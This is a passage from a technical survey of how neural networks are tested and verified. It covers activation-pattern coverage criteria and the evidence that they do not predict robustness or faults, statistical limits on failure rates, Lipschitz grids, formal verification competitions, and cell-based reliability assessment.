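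*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this finding to 540 models, including transformers and networks with smooth activation functions, for which the researchers recorded whether each unit's output was positive or negative. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, predicting from the nearest patterns in the last hidden layer alone gave about the same test accuracy as the full network. When they trained networks with a penalty that pushed the patterns within each class apart, training accuracy stayed high but test accuracy dropped sharply.

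Two classifiers can both be 95% accurate, however, and be wrong about different images. A tester wants groups in which the network is right about every input or wrong about every input, and grouping inputs by similar patterns does not guarantee this. In the seven-region network, the four tests above have the patterns 000, 100, 010 and 110. If patterns that differ in one unit count as the same, the tests also cover 101, 011 and 111. Coverage is then complete, even though no test lies beyond the line x + y = 1, where the third unit turns on.

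Cheng and colleagues measured how such a tolerance affects the result. The table shows their figures for MNIST, where the network mislabeled 1.19% of the validation images. The last column can be calculated from the other columns and this overall rate.

| Units allowed to differ | Images with an unvisited pattern | Error rate on those images | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 0.40% |
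| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 1.01% |

With no tolerance, the network mislabeled images with a visited pattern about a third as often as images overall. With a tolerance of two units, coverage rose to 99.4%, but the error rate on covered images was almost as high as the overall rate, and about 84% of all errors were in groups that counted as visited.

The grouping mattered even more for traffic signs. Cheng and colleagues monitored a quarter of the 84 units in one layer and recorded patterns for stop signs. The unvisited share fell from 32.92% with no tolerance to 4.58% when three units could differ. They recommend choosing the tolerance with labeled validation images so that an unvisited pattern often signals an error. This works well for flagging errors, but a tester who wants to trust the visited groups also needs a low error rate inside them.

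### Merging regions with similar functions

Two regions can have different patterns but nearly the same affine function, so Sattelberg and colleagues grouped the functions instead. For each of the ten digits, they took the affine function that computes that digit's output at each MNIST training image and sorted these functions into k clusters. They then replaced each digit's function at a test image with the average function of the nearest cluster, and used the ten replacements to classify the image. The table shows the accuracy for a network with one hidden layer and for two much deeper designs, Inception and ResNet.

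| Clusters per digit | One hidden layer | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 96.03% | 99.08% | 98.92% |
| 1 | 86.79% | 9.74% | 14.32% |
| 10 | 92.31% | 96.60% | 81.66% |
| 10,000 | 95.54% | 97.52% | 93.81% |

Ten clusters per digit preserved most of Inception's accuracy, which means many of its regions behave similarly. With ResNet, even 10,000 clusters per digit were not enough to match the accuracy of the network with one hidden layer. The number of clusters a tester needs therefore depends on the network, even among networks with similar accuracy on the same task.

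Accuracy can also stay high while the error rate rises severalfold. With ten clusters, Inception's error rate rose from 0.92% to 3.40%, so at least one test image in 41 received a different label. A tester who checked one input from each cluster would be testing an approximation that makes almost four times as many errors as the network.

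## Do tests chosen to cover activation patterns find more faults?

Tests chosen to cover activation patterns have not reliably found more faults than other tests. Testers cannot cover every pattern, so they use coarser criteria, such as the share of units that at least one test turns on. Across 100 image classifiers, these scores had little relation to robustness. In another study, tests generated to raise the share of units turned on usually found fewer defects. Coverage is better at measuring how varied a test set is, and it may help a little when searching for new failing inputs.

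### Why testers use coarser criteria

In He and colleagues' networks, nearly every image fell in its own linear region, so the number of activation patterns covered would roughly equal the number of tests. Even if a tester could list every pattern, choosing different tests would barely change how many were covered.

Coarser criteria use shorter lists of conditions. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units has 96 units to turn on and 2,048 pairs of units in adjacent hidden layers, so a few thousand tests might cover either list. *DeepTest* (2017), which describes a tool for testing the networks in self-driving cars, states the assumption behind this approach, which is that a network behaves similarly on all inputs with similar coverage. That assumption can fail even within a single region, and it is more likely to fail when more inputs are grouped together.

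### The main criteria

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. With t = 0, a ReLU counts as covered once any test turns it on, even if no test leaves it off.

In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed a finer set of criteria called DeepGauge. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records the lowest and highest output of each unit on the training data and divides that range into k equal sections. The score is the share of all these sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below this range. Top-k coverage is the share of units that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

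These criteria look at one unit at a time. Sun and colleagues proposed criteria for pairs of units in adjacent layers, adapting a rule from aviation software. That rule requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Under their sign-sign criterion, two tests cover a pair if:

1. the first unit is on for one test and off for the other,
2. every other unit in the first unit's layer stays the same, and
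3. the second unit, in the next layer, also switches.

In three related criteria, a change in the size of the outputs can replace one or both of the switches.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced surprise adequacy, also in 2018. It compares a test's activation trace, the list of outputs of chosen units, with the traces of the training inputs. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions. One estimates how likely the test's trace is, given the training traces, and the other measures its Euclidean distance from them. A test is surprising if its trace is unlikely or distant. To compute a coverage score, Kim, Feldt and Yoo divided the range of surprise values between a lower and an upper limit into buckets and counted the buckets that the tests reach.

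### Scores for a small test set

The four earlier tests of the seven-region network, at (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (¼, ¼), never turn on the third unit, so their neuron coverage with t = 0 is 2/3. A single test at (1, 1) turns on all three units and achieves 100% coverage, although it reaches only one region.

For multisection coverage, suppose each unit's output ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data and k is 5. Across the four tests, the first two units each output 0, ¼ and 1, so they reach three sections each. The third unit outputs only 0 and reaches one section, so the tests reach 7 of the 15 sections in total.

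The network has only one hidden layer, so each pair for the sign-sign criterion can consist of a hidden unit and the network's label, which is "yes" when the output exceeds ½. The tests at (−1, −1) and (1, −1) differ only in the first unit, and their labels are "no" and "yes", so they cover the first pair. Similarly, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) cover the second pair. Covering the third pair requires another test at (1, 1), which differs from (¼, ¼) only in the third unit and changes the label from "no" to "yes".

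| Tests | Regions | Neuron coverage | Multisection (k = 5) | Sign-sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) alone | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 3 |
| The four earlier tests | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 15 | 2 of 3 |
| All five | 5 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 3 |

Suppose the network's label is wrong only in the strip of triangle 110 where x + y is between 0.5 and 0.7. All five tests pass. A sixth test at (0.3, 0.3) would reveal the error, but it would not raise any score in the table, so a tester who kept only tests that add coverage would discard it.

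### How easily can tests saturate neuron coverage?

Critics of neuron coverage often mention Sun and colleagues' finding that about 25 random inputs can bring it close to 100%. Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on MNIST, with three to five hidden layers of 20 to 100 units. For each network, they picked 25 test images at random and, to raise coverage, replaced every zero pixel value with a random one between 0 and 0.1. The altered images reached almost 100% coverage on all ten networks and included no adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues call the pixels "input neurons", so brightening them may have directly raised the score.

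Unaltered images cover much less. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), ten random inputs covered an average of 30.5% of the units in three networks, with a threshold of 0. *DeepXplore* reports that all 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three other networks. Judged by these figures alone, 25 altered images would be a more adequate test set than 10,000 real digits, but the studies used different networks and possibly different thresholds.

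Unusual inputs can bring the score to its maximum even faster. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* found that two corner-case inputs were enough for full neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small convolutional network. Many more such inputs were still undiscovered, so full coverage would have been a poor reason to stop testing.

The score also depends heavily on the threshold or number of sections the tester chooses. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, ran the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images through a 54-layer ResNet. Neuron coverage was 99.95% with a threshold of 0.3, 84% with 0.6 and 20% with 0.9. Multisection coverage fell from 99% with 10 sections per unit to 58% with 10,000. A target such as "90% coverage" therefore means little unless the tester has an independent reason for choosing that threshold or number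 of sections.

### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

Dong and colleagues asked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each classifier three times, each time adding the adversarial examples from a different attack, for a total of 100 networks. They measured each network's coverage on the standard test set and estimated its robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score approximates how much an input must change before the network's label for it can change. The Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast the output can change anywhere.

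Using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks, Dong and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29. Ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage had the lower score in about 58% to 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one on CIFAR-10, for the criterion that counts outputs above the training range.

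This comparison holds the test set fixed and varies the network, whereas a tester usually has one network and must choose the tests. Even if the correlation across networks is low, test sets with higher coverage could still find more faults in a given network.

In a second comparison, a little closer to the tester's problem, Dong and colleagues measured how much coverage rose when they added the adversarial examples to the test set, and how much robustness rose after retraining. The two gains were not positively correlated for any criterion, and the correlation was negative for top-k coverage and CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10. They point out that retraining can produce a rather different network instead of repairing a particular fault, which complicates the comparison.

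### What happens when a generator seeks coverage?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test sets with two well-known attack algorithms, to which they added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage. In most of their experiments, test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural inputs, and produced predictions that were less evenly spread over the classes.

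Coverage can mislead such a search because a small move in the input can change the label without switching any unit, or turn on a new unit without changing the label, as happened in the seven-region network. A generator built to increase coverage would favor the move that turns on a new unit, even though it doesn't cross the decision boundary. In an image classifier, turning on a rarely active unit may also require a large change to the image, which could explain why the inputs looked less natural.

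*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with attacks that follow the network's gradient. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) cites it as evidence that coverage-guided generation is less effective. This is unsurprising if the goal is to find adversarial examples, because the gradient directly shows which small changes affect the label most.

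Coverage-guided tools find many failing inputs, but the guidance may not be the reason. Structural coverage criteria divide a network's behavior into small cells. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found adversarial examples throughout these cells, while natural inputs were very sparse there. It argues that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples, not from high coverage.

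To cover a pair of units, Sun and colleagues' generator starts from a correctly labeled image. It then uses a linear program to find the closest image that switches both units but keeps the rest of the activation pattern the same through the first unit's layer. If there is no such image, the generator tries another starting image. On VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier, they used groups of units instead of single ones, and 10.5% to 14.6% of the generated tests were adversarial.

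For comparison, they sampled 100,000 random images close to one MNIST digit for each of their ten networks, and found adversarial examples for only one network. But random changes are a weak baseline because their effects on the output mostly cancel out. The linear program also looks for the smallest change, which helps it find adversarial examples whatever the coverage target. A fairer experiment would run the same search with and without the coverage conditions.

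### Criteria that model the spread of activations

One reply to these results is that neuron coverage is too crude, because it reduces each unit to on or off and ignores how units vary together. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage (NLC), which uses the units' actual outputs. For a layer with m units, the score is

NLC = (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of the outputs of units i and j over the test set, and the sum covers every pair of units, including each unit with itself. The network's score is the sum over its layers. Tests that produce widely spread outputs score higher, and there is no threshold to choose.

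Yuan and colleagues compared criteria by whether they ranked test sets in an expected order. For example, 10,000 real images should score above 100 images copied many times with added noise. Adversarial examples should score above ordinary test images, and ordinary images should score above a smaller set of altered images that the network still labeled the same way. Only NLC ranked the last two sets as expected.

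Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, dispute both the criterion and this way of judging it. They point out that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last.

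The order of the images had a smaller but still noticeable effect on real data. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times for each network. The lowest NLC score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the score in every case, so the other layers hardly affected it. And because NLC has no maximum, a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

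They also question the expected ranking of test sets. A set of only edge cases can find many faults and still cover little of the network's normal behavior, so a good criterion need not score adversarial examples higher. When they tested one of the expected rankings with deliberately introduced faults, a set of altered images that was expected to be weaker detected 46 of 101 faults, and the ordinary test set detected 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

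Another approach, input distribution coverage, models the inputs instead of the units. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numerical features, and counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that it has correlated strongly with fault detection. This measure doesn't depend on activation patterns, so its success would not show that covering regions is useful.

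### Scoring a test set and guiding a search

A coverage criterion may still help testers generate and choose inputs even if its scores are a poor measure of test quality. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, describes the usual procedure. A program starts with a pool of inputs, alters some of them, runs the network on them, and uses the change in coverage to decide which inputs to alter next and how. It stops when it reaches a target score or runs out of time. Testers also use coverage to choose which unlabeled inputs to label, since labels are often the most expensive part of a test.

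A criterion used to score tests needs a known maximum, and adding or reordering tests must not lower the score. A criterion used to guide a search only has to rank the next candidates well enough that the search does better with it than without it. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could be useful for guiding a search, though they object to it as a score.

The newest measurements suggest that the benefit is small. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven criteria on five transformer-based language models, including recent criteria that model the distribution of activations or causal links between units. Guiding the search by the coverage of individual units increased the number of adversarial inputs by either 4.56% or 3.35%, as the paper reports both figures. If the increase is relative, even the higher figure would mean only about 46 more adversarial inputs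 for a search that would otherwise find 1,000. Measuring coverage in a large model also takes computing time that a tester could spend running more inputs.

When used as scores, the criteria measured variety better than they detected errors. In 26 of 33 configurations they tracked how widely the inputs were distributed, and in 30 of 33 they tracked how evenly the inputs covered different categories. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. Ren and colleagues conclude that failing inputs add coverage mostly because they are new rather than because they fail.

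In image classifiers, too, a new activation pattern alone is a poor sign of a fault, since almost every image produces one. Guo and colleagues still list how structural coverage relates to the goals of testing as an open problem.

### What counts as a fault?

Most of these studies count adversarial examples as faults, partly because attacks can produce them in large numbers. Kim and colleagues note that developers also worry about coding mistakes, badly chosen training settings, and ordinary inputs that the network mislabels. Researchers have rarely checked whether coverage helps find these other faults, so the poor results with adversarial examples may not hold for them.

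Counting faults is harder in a neural network than in ordinary software, where a programmer can often trace several failures to one mistake and fix them together. An attack can produce a thousand failing versions of the same photograph. A generator that only alters that photograph scores very well if each version counts as a fault, but poorly if they all count as one. Harel-Canada and colleagues' check on how evenly predictions were spread over the classes addresses part of this problem, because it penalizes a generator when nearly all its tests receive the same few labels.

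A failure should also be realistic. Sun and colleagues assume that two images have the same correct label if no pixel differs by more than a set limit. This is reasonable for small changes, but a heavily altered image may no longer have a clear correct label. When they required units in VGG16 to go beyond their usual range, 22.7% of the tests were adversarial, compared with at most 14.6% under the ordinary sign-sign criterion. But the changes to the images were much larger, so the higher rate doesn't mean the out-of-range criterion found more faults that would matter in use.

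If a system's requirements are explicit, testers can cover the requirements instead of the network's units. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) studies stress tests for machine-learning systems that stimulate the nervous system. It includes a criterion that records which constraints the tests have violated, so a thousand violations of the same constraint count only once. Few image classifiers have requirements that anyone could write down this way.

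Mutation testing avoids the problem of counting faults by introducing known ones. The tester makes many altered versions of a network, called mutants, either by changing the trained network directly or by introducing a mistake before training. A test set detects a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original, and its score is the share of mutants it detects. Each mutant is a separate fault by construction, but it may not resemble the faults developers make. Kim and colleagues say there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults, and they recommend using mutants until one exists.

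Studies that compare coverage with detected faults also need to control for the number of tests. Adding tests can raise but never lower neuron coverage and the number of faults found, so the two would rise together even if choosing tests for coverage didn't help find faults. A fair comparison would use test sets of equal size, some chosen for coverage and others chosen at random from the same pool of inputs.

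Such comparisons have been difficult partly because each criterion came with its own software, and some had no public code. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines neuron coverage and its variants, surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, coverage of decision boundaries, and mutation scores in one program. A tester could use it to check whether the test sets with the highest coverage also detect the most mutants of a given network.

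## What can a finite test set establish when most regions go untested?

A finite test set can put an upper limit on how often a network fails in use, and the number of regions doesn't affect that limit. After 10,000 independent tests from the operational distribution with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests with no failures. Tests alone can't show that a network is right on every input. Formal verifiers can prove some claims of that kind without listing the regions, but mostly for networks with few input variables or for small changes to one input.

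### A failure rate from 10,000 tests

Let p be the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from the operational distribution. A test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.03%, 10,000 tests all pass with probability 0.9997^10,000, which is just under 5%. If p is higher, they are even less likely to all pass. A tester who sees no failures and concludes that p is below 0.03% therefore has at most a 5% chance of being misled. For any number of tests, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the limit

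p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For example, suppose the inputs to the seven-region network are spread evenly over the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1, and the network's label is wrong only in the strip of triangle 110 where x + y is between 0.5 and 0.7. The strip covers 3% of the square, so the chance that 100 random tests all miss it is 0.97^100, or 4.8%, which agrees with the limit of 3/100.

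This derivation does not use the number of regions. In the earlier Good–Turing example, more than 96% of future inputs would fall in regions that the 10,000 tests had not visited. But nearly every test also landed in a region that no other test had reached. If the network passed them all, the tester has nearly 10,000 examples of it working in a region that was new at the time.

The limit applies only to the average over all inputs. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a system that labels a million images a day would fail about 300 times a day, and all the failures could involve one rare kind of image. If a network always mislabels a kind of image that makes up 0.02% of the inputs, and makes no other errors, it still has a 14% chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

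A single failure doesn't make the tests useless. With one failure in 10,000, the 95% limit rises to about 0.047%.

### What invalidates the limit

The tests have to represent the inputs the network will receive in use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability result from one environment to another. If 1% of future images are taken at night and the test set has none, the network could fail on all of them, so its failure rate could be as high as 1.03%. The tests also have to be independent. If 10,000 video frames come from 100 scenes and the frames within a scene are nearly identical, they count as about 100 tests, and the limit rises to 3%.

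Reusing tests to improve the network also breaks the argument. A network that has memorized the answers to all 10,000 tests will pass them however often it fails on other inputs. Using the tests to choose between finished versions weakens the result too. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions, each with a failure rate of 0.05%, and keeps one that passes every test. Each version has a 0.7% chance of passing, so if their results are independent, there is about a 49% chance that at least one passes. To allow for the choice, the tester can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/100, which raises the limit on the failure rate to 0.076%.

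Repairs cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so the tester needs a long run without failures after the fix. Retraining a network can change its answers on any input, so the tester should start again with new tests.

Finally, someone has to judge whether each output is correct. If reviewers miss half of all failures at random, the limit doubles to 0.06%. If they always miss one kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs. At five seconds per image, judging 10,000 images takes about 14 hours, and judging the 3 million needed for a limit of one in a million takes about two years of full-time work.

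### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Some systems need far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for passenger aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They consider this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement. Their example system processes ten inputs per second and is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its failure rate per input can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If it only just meets the requirement, the expected time to the first failure is about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces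 this to 114 years.

Faster testing can help if the system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input per day would need only 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A small neural network can also often run much faster than real time. But for the system with ten inputs per second, the 3/n rule requires about 10¹⁵ tests, and the tester would need a correct answer for each.

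They also considered whether a tester could extrapolate from the rate at which debugging improves a program. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 bugs, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in real data. The total testing time for a command and control system was 22 times its estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

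Another idea is to run three versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and they fail independently, two or more fail together on only about 3 in 10¹² inputs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Neural networks trained on the same data could easily have the same problem.

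Littlewood and Strigini also give a Bayesian version of the argument, which starts from the tester's beliefs before the test. For a tester who knows nothing in advance, the probability that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will last a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. A tester who wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000, must have good reason before testing to believe it is that reliable.

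A development method's good record helps little. If a method has produced an adequate system ten times out of ten, the same statistical approach gives a probability of only 11/12 that it will do so again. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

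### Grids and slope limits

A claim about every input needs different evidence, because one untested input can refute it. Testing a grid with 10 points per axis takes 10ⁿ tests for a network with n inputs, which is 100 for two inputs, 100,000 for five and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an image with 784 pixels. Even then, the tests could miss a spike in the network's output between grid points.

A Lipschitz bound limits how far the output at an untested point can differ from the output at a nearby tested one. The bound is a number K such that the output changes by at most K × δ whenever no input changes by more than δ. In the seven-region network K is 2, because the output changes fastest in triangle 110, where it equals x + y.

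Suppose we want to show that this network's output never exceeds 1.2 on the square above. We divide the square into a 10 × 10 grid of small squares and test the center of each. Every point is within 0.1 of a center in both coordinates, so its output is within 0.2 of the output at that center. The highest tested output is 1, so the output is at most 1.2 everywhere in the square. These 100 tests prove the claim however many regions the square contains.

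Littlewood and Strigini rule out this kind of reasoning for ordinary software, whose output can jump after a tiny change in the input. A ReLU network is continuous and has finitely many affine pieces, so some finite K always exists. A tester can't find K from outputs alone. The earlier spike had a slope of 100,000, but all eleven tests returned zero. A tester who knows the weights can calculate an upper bound on K by finding the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit in each layer, then multiplying these sums together. For the seven-region network this gives 2 × 3 = 6, three times the true value, so the grid needs 900 tests instead of 100.

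With many inputs, even knowing K exactly is of little use. If the highest tested output is ε below the limit we want to prove, each test covers a cube with sides of 2ε/K. Covering every combination of n inputs between 0 and 1 takes at least (K/(2ε))ⁿ tests, however we arrange them. The earlier linear model with 784 weights of 0.05 or −0.05 has a K of 39.2. With ε = 1, covering its inputs takes 20 points per axis, or about 10¹⁰²⁰ tests. Yet this model has only one linear region, and if we know the weights, we can find its highest output by setting the pixels with positive weights to 1 and the rest to 0.

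### Proving a claim for many regions at once

Formal verifiers use the weights in a similar way, but for networks with many regions. They replace some of the ReLUs with linear bounds that hold whether each ReLU is active or inactive, so they don't have to check each region separately.

A verifier first calculates a range for each unit's z over the chosen set of inputs, from l to u. If the whole range is positive or the whole range is negative, the unit never switches and the verifier can treat it exactly. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and its output h must satisfy

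h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these limits form a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. Researchers call this a relaxation, because it allows everything the real unit can do and some things it can't. A claim that holds for the relaxed network must also hold for the real one. If the claim fails for the relaxed network, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with a particular unit on and one with it off.

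We can use this to prove the same limit of 1.2 on the same square. All three units are unstable there. The limits for the first two are h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (y + 1)/2, and h₃ is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1. Together they allow an output of up to 1.5, for example at (½, ½), so the relaxation isn't tight enough. Splitting on the first unit gives two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, the first unit is off and the output is at most h₂, which is at most 1.
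- If x ≥ 0, the first unit returns exactly x, but the limits still allow 1.5 at (1, 0), so we also split on the second unit. If y ≤ 0, the output is at most x, which is at most 1. If y ≥ 0, the output is x + y − h₃, which is at most 1 because h₃ ≥ x + y − 1.

Three cases prove that the output never exceeds 1, although the square contains parts of five regions. We never had to split on the third unit. In the worst case, a verifier has to split on every unstable unit, which amounts to listing the activation regions.

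The amount of splitting depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. For example, a unit that is always on can be replaced by two units, since z = relu(z − c) − relu(c − z) + c. This leaves the function unchanged but adds an activation boundary at z = c. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a tool called ReluSplitter that makes stable units unstable in a similar way to create harder problems for verifiers.

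### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest competition, held in July 2026. The best tools combined linear limits with splitting and ran on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results for five groups of networks.

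| Networks | Inputs | Weights and biases | Each claim covers | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | Part of the input space | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded input space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image generators | 5 | 500,000–68 million | Small ranges of the inputs | 8 | 12 | 1 |
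| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | A box around rewordings of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one photograph | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden units each. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of Nⁿ/n! gives about 20 billion regions for an untrained network of that size with five inputs. Three tools settled all 186 verification problems within a limit of about two minutes each. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and others never finished.

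SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much splitting matters. It looks for counterexamples and then tries a relaxation, without ever splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu claims, but 120 of the 121 claims that α,β-CROWN proved for a set of malware classifiers.

Verification can handle large networks if the claim is narrow enough. The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million weights and biases, and some of the claims about it concern changes to a single pixel. Among the groups in the table, only the safety certificates include claims about the whole input space, and their networks have at most six inputs.

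Another entry, SobolBox, relies on sampling. It runs the network on well-spread points, then searches near the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it can declare that a claim holds. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On the 21 image-generator problems, which have only five inputs, it gave two wrong answers, apparently because it missed counterexamples that other tools found.

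Proofs can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they don't yet require tools to supply proofs that others can check. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a claim on one computer but not on another. Littlewood and Strigini warned more generally that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

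### Weighting cells by use

Cell-based reliability assessment can combine proofs with test results. The tester divides the inputs into cells, estimates how often each occurs in use, and adds up

failure rate = Σ wᵢ × λᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate inside that cell. A cell can be a small box in the input space or any group that the tester can recognize, such as photographs taken at night.

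For example, we can divide the square into its four quadrants. The faulty strip covers 12% of the upper right quadrant, and the other three have no errors. If each quadrant receives the same share of inputs, the failure rate is 0.25 × 12% = 3%. If 70% of inputs later come from the upper right quadrant, the failure rate rises to 8.4%. We can calculate this without new tests if inputs remain evenly spread within each quadrant.

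This flexibility requires more tests. Suppose 10,000 failure-free tests are divided equally among 100 cells. To be 95% confident that all 100 limits are correct, the tester must allow each limit only a 0.05% chance of being wrong, which gives a limit of about 7.3% per cell. That limit holds for any mixture of the cells. If the cells occur equally often in use, the pooled tests give a limit of 0.03%, but only for that mixture.

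If the correct answer is known throughout a cell, a proof can justify setting λᵢ to zero there. For a cell with neither tests nor a proof, the only safe value is 1. Activation regions therefore make poor cells. In the Good–Turing example, more than 96% of the weight would fall in untested cells, so the upper limit on the failure rate would be above 96%, whereas pooling the same tests gives a limit of 0.03%.

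Small boxes around test images have the same weakness. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel alters the correct label. These proofs cover almost none of the photographs the network would be given in use, because a new photograph rarely matches a test image that closely. But if the test images represent future ones, the verifier should succeed on about 66% of those too. This estimate also comes from a random sample and doesn't depend on the number of regions.

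Testers also have to estimate each cell's weight. Dividing the values of each of 784 pixels into just two ranges makes about 10²³⁶ cells, far too many for this, so they need cells based on a few features, as when Pal and colleagues grouped sensor recordings by activity. Testers then have to check that each cell's failure rate stays the same when the mix of inputs inside it changes.

### Which claims depend on the number of regions?

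The table lists the evidence for each type of claim. "Indirectly" means that more activation boundaries can make a proof slower without changing what it establishes.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does the region count enter? |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate in use is below 0.03% | 10,000 independent, correctly judged tests from the operational distribution, with no failures | No |
| The failure rate in use is below one in a billion | About 3 billion such tests, or strong evidence from elsewhere | No |
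| The failure rate stays low if the mix of known cells changes | Enough tests or a proof in every cell | Only if the cells are regions |
| The output stays within a limit on a whole set of inputs, tested from outside | A grid and a known Lipschitz bound | No |
| The same claim, with access to the weights | A proof by relaxation and splitting | Indirectly |
| The next input will fall in a region that a test has visited | Few regions that exactly one test visited | Yes, through the number visited once |

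## Does region counting carry over to language models?

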